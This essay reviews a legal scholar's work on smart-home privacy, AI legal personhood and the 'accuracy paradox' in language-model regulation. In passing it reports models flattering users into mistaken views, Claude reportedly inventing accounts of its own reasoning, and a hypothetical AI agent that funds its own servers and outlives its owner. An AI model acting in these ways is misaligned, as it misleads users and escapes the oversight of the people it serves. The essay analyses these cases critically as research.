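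People inside the home may be more exposed than the neighbours. Urquhart and Chen cite research finding that the person who brings smart devices into a home, usually a man, tends to keep control of them. Others in the home may not have the app. One study describes a husband who used a smart lock to monitor who entered and left his home, and landlords who read transcripts from smart speakers. Other work documents abusers who track and threaten partners through technology they are authorised to use. A security tool could make this worse if it gives the same person a view of everyone's devices.

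Chen and colleagues answer that exempting a householder does not exempt the company, and that laws on privacy and confidential communications still apply. The exemption they propose is also partial, since the householder would keep the duty not to abuse the system. This answer works well for the neighbour, who can complain to a regulator or sue, but much less well for an abused partner, who would have to assert her rights against the person she fears. An abuser could even use data rights himself, for instance to demand footage from the doorbell she installed to keep him away. Better default settings and separate accounts, which only the vendor can provide, would probably protect her more than a right of access.

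Chen's later work continues to address these problems. The University of Sheffield lists an article on the obstacles to securing smart homes whose title quotes a complaint about "pushing the products and shiny things rather than fundamental security". Another article is about complying with the GDPR when vulnerable people use smart devices, and *Putting the right P in PIMS* is about protecting their data through personal information management systems, such as Databox. Urquhart and Chen had already warned that these systems can require a lot of oversight from their users, which is an obvious difficulty for someone who needs help to use them. Chen also won funding with colleagues at Brunel University London for a project on interface design and trust, described in Horizon Digital Economy Research's *New interdisciplinary project to promote trust by design in smart homes*.

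### Public messages through home devices

Chen now leads The Internet of Tactical Engagement, a project on using smart home devices to send messages to households. A public authority might show a health message on a smart TV or play a flood warning through a speaker, and could tailor either to what the devices reveal about the people at home. The project's main question, as set out in the University of Sheffield's *The Internet of Tactical Engagement (IoTE)*, is when, if ever, people would accept such messages from public authorities and civil society organisations. The researchers chose public communications because these may serve a public interest that commercial advertising lacks, and they avoided political targeting as too controversial.

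Chen and the research associate Sheli Smith work with partners that include the UK's data protection regulator and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. They used design fiction, in which people invent scenes from possible futures to discuss them. Legal and technical experts, regulators and campaigners helped create four short videos on climate change, public health, disaster response and cybersecurity. Researchers can show the videos to focus groups or citizens' juries and ask what viewers would tolerate.

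The videos are prompts for discussion. The university's account of the project includes no findings on public opinion, and Chen's 2026 profile still describes the work as ongoing.

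## Legal personhood, accuracy and AI

Chen's 2019 article with Paul Burgess is about the boundaries of legal personhood. A smart doorbell is not a legal person, so it has no legal duties. If it records a neighbour's conversation, lawyers can argue about whether the householder or the manufacturer is responsible. Chen's later work on AI is mostly about language models, especially how far regulators should rely on accuracy to make them safe.

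### An intelligence that nobody made

Chen and Burgess imagine a "spontaneous intelligence", which arises by itself, and use it to question the lines the law draws between humans, AI, companies and animals. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor review the wider debate and group Chen and Burgess's article with work that uses thought experiments about AI to stretch the idea of personhood. In a well-known earlier example, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI could serve as a trustee and whether it could claim constitutional rights.

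Much of the case against AI personhood depends on AI having a maker, so an intelligence without one is a useful test. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) divides the possible reasons for personhood into instrumental ones, where the status is useful to others, and inherent ones, where the entity deserves it. He thinks most legal systems could grant an AI personhood, but that none is required to and all should refrain for now.

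The main instrumental reason for giving AI legal personhood is to have someone to hold responsible when a machine acts unpredictably. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause. Chesterman replies that a self-driving car owns nothing, so making it liable would only help its manufacturer avoid paying. A company can also hide the people behind it, but it is at least a group of people, and courts can hold those people liable in cases of fraud. He would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against harm.

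Each of those remedies depends on a person behind the machine. A spontaneous intelligence would have no developer to keep records and perhaps no owner to buy insurance, so nobody could use it to avoid liability, and a victim would have nobody else to sue. Chesterman's best objection therefore loses much of its force. Personhood still wouldn't compensate a victim unless the intelligence had money, and it would need some form of personhood to own any. Novelli and colleagues cite research showing a similar circularity in American case law, where courts often treat the ability to sue or make contracts as a condition of personhood, although these abilities are consequences of it.

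A less exotic case raises much the same problem. Someone could design an AI agent that earns money and pays for its own servers, and the agent could keep running after its owner dies.

Inherent reasons for legal personhood depend much less on where an intelligence came from. Chesterman warns against the "android fallacy", the tendency to credit anything that behaves socially with moral agency, and stresses the difference between sentience and its simulation. A being that can suffer presumably has the same moral claim whether an engineer designed it or it arose by accident. Nobody designed animals either, and the law still mostly denies them personhood. The lack of a maker therefore strengthens the practical argument for an intelligence's personhood but leaves the moral argument largely unchanged.

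The law can also grant partial personhood. Companies can own property and sue, but they can't marry and have no data protection rights under EU law. Young children have rights but generally need an adult to act for them in court. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, treats personhood as a bundle whose contents can vary. Under this approach, lawmakers could let a spontaneous intelligence have a bank account without letting it vote.

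The American states of Idaho and Utah passed laws in 2022 and 2024 respectively against recognising AI, animals, nature or inanimate objects as persons. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, calls such a backlash "virtually inevitable" as campaigns for non-human rights continue. An intelligence that arose spontaneously might fall outside the wording of these laws, because "artificial" usually means made by somebody. A court would probably interpret the word broadly enough to include it, but the laws share a problem with Chen's lists of forbidden data uses, which cover only what their drafters thought of.

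Even without a ban, courts would be unlikely to recognise an AI as a legal person on their own. In the American research that Novelli and colleagues cite, a basis in statute was the most common condition for an artificial entity's personhood, at 45%. Public support is also weak. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) found that 33% of participants accepted or leaned towards the view that at least some sentient AIs are persons, compared with 48% for animals. But only 54% took that view of corporations, whose legal personhood is undisputed, so the answers may reflect what people mean by "person" more than what they think the law should do.

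Burgess has continued to work on legal personhood. Burgess and Chia Matallana's *Artificial intelligences and legal persons as rule of law subjects* examines who can claim protection from arbitrary state power. Chen has since turned to AI systems that people already use.

### The accuracy paradox

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can produce a false statement, usually called a hallucination, as fluently as a true one. For example, ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian user that he had murdered his children, and Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying.

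In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) use "hallucination" to cover not only false statements but also flattery, oversimplification, a false impression of consensus, and worse answers for people who write ungrammatically. They argue that regulators and companies treat accuracy as the main solution, and that pursuing it alone can make the harms worse. They call this the accuracy paradox, which became the title of the version in *Computer Law & Security Review*. They describe accuracy as necessary but insufficient.

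Part of this follows from the definition. If flattery counts as hallucination, a model can hallucinate without getting a fact wrong, and improving its factual accuracy won't prevent this. The claim that greater accuracy can do harm is more interesting, and Li and colleagues support it by contrasting accuracy with trustworthiness, individual autonomy and social progression.

### When better models make careless users

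On trustworthiness, they point out that a model can combine true statements into a misleading whole. They also argue that people stop checking a model that is usually right, and that it gets harder to see how models reach their answers as they grow more complex.

A more accurate model can leave more errors uncaught if its users become much worse at spotting them. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions with 95% accuracy, and its users catch 90% of its 50 errors, leaving five uncaught. A better model answers the same questions with 99% accuracy and makes only ten errors, but its users have become complacent and catch just 5% of them, leaving an average of 9.5 uncaught.

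The paradox is therefore possible, but in this example users would have to become much less vigilant. In general, the share of errors that users miss has to grow by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. Here the errors fell to a fifth, so the share missed would have to rise more than fivefold, from 10% to over 50%. At exactly 50%, users would miss five errors, the same number as before.

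The paradox also can't harm users who were careless from the start. If they missed half of the first model's errors, they missed 25, and the second model makes only ten in total. The danger is greatest for people who used to check nearly everything, as a careful lawyer or doctor might. The calculation also leaves out that people may ask a model they trust more questions, or more important ones, which would increase the danger.

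Li and colleagues cite an experiment on over-reliance and a survey in which knowledge workers who were more confident in AI reported less critical thinking. This evidence makes some drop in checking plausible. But their argument depends on how that drop compares with the drop in errors, and they don't make that comparison.

They cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study, as evidence about hidden reasoning. They use it to support the view that what looks like reasoning in some AI models is often pattern matching, and that it collapses on harder problems. The study tested models such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, so its results may not hold for later ones.

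Li and colleagues also claim that users need to follow a model's reasoning before they can trust its output. That goes too far where people can check the output directly, as mathematicians can with a proof written for a computer to verify. The claim is still persuasive where no such check exists, as with advice on a divorce. A model that reasons well may still produce a false explanation of how it reached its answer.

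### Influence without falsehood

A chatbot can also steer people without telling them anything false, which is the core of the argument about autonomy. Li and colleagues mention reports that ChatGPT recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer called this a hallucination and said the company didn't run ads. If the programme was real, the recommendation would have passed an accuracy test.

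To show how powerful such influence can be, they cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with OpenAI's GPT-4. They report that GPT-4 beat human persuaders in 64.4% of cases when it could tailor its arguments, and that it made people "81.2% more likely" to move towards its side. These look like the same result in different units. A 64.4% chance means odds of 64.4 to 35.6, or about 1.81 to 1, which is 81% better than even odds, so the larger figure is almost certainly an increase in odds. As a probability, the rise is from 50% to 64.4%, which is still a substantial advantage but sounds much less dramatic.

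They also worry about influence that builds up over many conversations in steps too small to notice. The GPT-4 experiment offers no evidence of this, since it measured people's views after a single debate.

None of this shows that a more accurate model manipulates people more. Li and colleagues often treat accuracy and fluency as if they increase together, reasoning that developers who want a model to seem reliable will make it sound confident. That may happen, but a regulator who tests whether answers are correct does not reward a confident tone.

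Their argument about flattery is stronger. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. A model can therefore do well on a test of isolated questions and still drift towards a user's mistaken view over a long conversation. Accuracy tests could catch some of this if they covered whole conversations, so the problem is as much a reason to improve those tests as to look beyond accuracy.

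### From accurate profiles to accurate answers

The argument about society draws on Chen's 2018 article *The Dangers of Accuracy*, on the less obvious side of the data quality principle in data protection law. Li and colleagues take two ideas from it. One is that equality law sometimes requires people to ignore accurate information, so that those who differ can be treated as if they were equal. An employer might correctly predict which applicants will soon take parental leave, but the law forbids acting on the prediction. The other is that ambiguity leaves people room to judge for themselves.

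Both ideas work well for knowledge about a particular person, such as an advertising profile. The 2025 paper extends them to a model's output about the world in general, where they are less convincing. Someone may lose out when an insurer learns the truth about them, but it is hard to see what anyone loses when a chatbot gives the correct dose for a medicine.

The extension makes more sense for contested questions in politics, history or ethics, where Li and colleagues fear that developers will favour safe, mainstream answers to avoid legal trouble and that minority views will fade. They cite a comparison of 21 language models that found measurable political leanings, and an experiment with 293 writers in which stories written with AI help were more alike than those written without it.

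A third study, of 54 people writing essays, found that those who used an AI assistant had lower brain connectivity and felt less ownership of their work. But these effects come from using AI at all, so an inaccurate model might well have produced them too. Li and colleagues also argue that personalised answers will drive social groups apart while mainstream defaults pull everyone together, though they concede that the two effects might cancel out.

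### What the law asks for

Regulators have good reasons to care about accuracy. It can be measured, at least for factual questions, and errors about individuals can ruin reputations. The accuracy principle also gives the Norwegian user a legal complaint that he could not easily base on "epistemic integrity", the broader standard Li and colleagues prefer. Some regulators mean more by accuracy than a high score. Li and colleagues themselves report that the Swedish data protection authority recommends systems that look up sources before answering, along with human review and confidence thresholds, which are both ways of dealing with a model that is still sometimes wrong.

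Li and colleagues' criticism of the GDPR is the most persuasive part of their legal analysis. The right to have personal data corrected assumes there is a record to correct. A model that generates a false criminal accusation may have no record of the person to amend, and its output may change the next time someone asks. Article 22, on automated decisions, doesn't help much either, because a chatbot that gradually shapes someone's opinions has made no decision about them.

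The EU's AI Act will require "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems once that part of it applies. Li and colleagues object that this leaves out most everyday uses of language models. One of their examples, evaluating CVs, is mistaken because the Act's high-risk list covers software that filters job applications. They also object that the Act's extra duties for the largest models depend heavily on computing power, although a small model can mislead people just as effectively.

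The paper is about the law's overreliance on accuracy, so it is an odd place to complain that the Act demands accuracy too rarely. Its authors might reply that the Act treats accuracy as sufficient wherever the requirement applies. But the provision that requires accuracy also requires robustness and cybersecurity, and another requires human oversight.

Li and colleagues say the Act's ban on manipulation covers only intentional conduct that causes significant harm. The harm threshold is high, and ordinary flattery would rarely meet it. But their reading of intent is too narrow, because the ban covers manipulative techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour.

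The Digital Services Act fits the argument least well. Its main provision on accuracy requires online services to report the error rates of the automated tools they use to moderate content, which gives little indication of how lawmakers view a chatbot's answers. Li and colleagues see some use in the Act's requirement that very large platforms assess risks to fundamental rights, but they doubt that rights interpreted before language models existed will cover new kinds of discrimination.

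### Remedies

Li and colleagues want models to express uncertainty and decline to answer when they can't answer reliably. In the invented example, suppose the 99% accurate model marked 50 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, and those 50 included eight of its ten errors. A user who carefully checked only the marked answers would miss two errors, fewer than careful users of the first model would miss. This is probably their best proposal, because it shows people which answers to check. It also depends on measuring accuracy, since the only way to know whether a model marks the right answers as doubtful is to compare its answers with the correct ones.

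Li and colleagues also want models to present competing views on contested subjects and say where those views come from, with "pluralism audits" to check that they do. They don't explain who would decide which subjects are contested or which views to include. An auditor who got this wrong could give a fringe medical theory equal standing with the evidence. Presenting more views also gives people more to read, and they themselves complain that AI has made text easy to produce and hard to evaluate.

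Finally, they suggest judging hallucination by its setting, since an invented detail is harmful in a medical summary but may be welcome in a short story. This is sensible, though a general-purpose chatbot has to infer whether the user wants facts or invention.

### Explanations and legal tests

Li and colleagues also want users to be able to question a model's reasoning. This seems to conflict with *Right to an Explanation Considered Harmful*, which Chen wrote with Andy Crabtree and Lachlan Urquhart. But the accuracy paper also gives a reason to be wary of explanations, citing a report that Anthropic's model Claude made up plausible accounts of its reasoning when asked to explain itself. A legal right to such explanations could leave people worse off by reassuring those who ought to complain.

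The accuracy paper came partly out of AdSoLve, the project on the limitations of language models. The grants for AdSoLve and for Chen's research on public messages in smart homes helped to fund it. The University of Sheffield also lists a rapid evidence review among his publications. The review, in the journal *AI & Society*, covers how researchers evaluate language models for legal uses and what gaps remain.

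The choice of test matters in legal work because marking each sentence true or false doesn't catch omissions. A model might summarise a tenancy agreement without any false statements but leave out the clause on ending it early. The summary would get full marks, and the tenant could still end up paying six months' rent on an empty flat.
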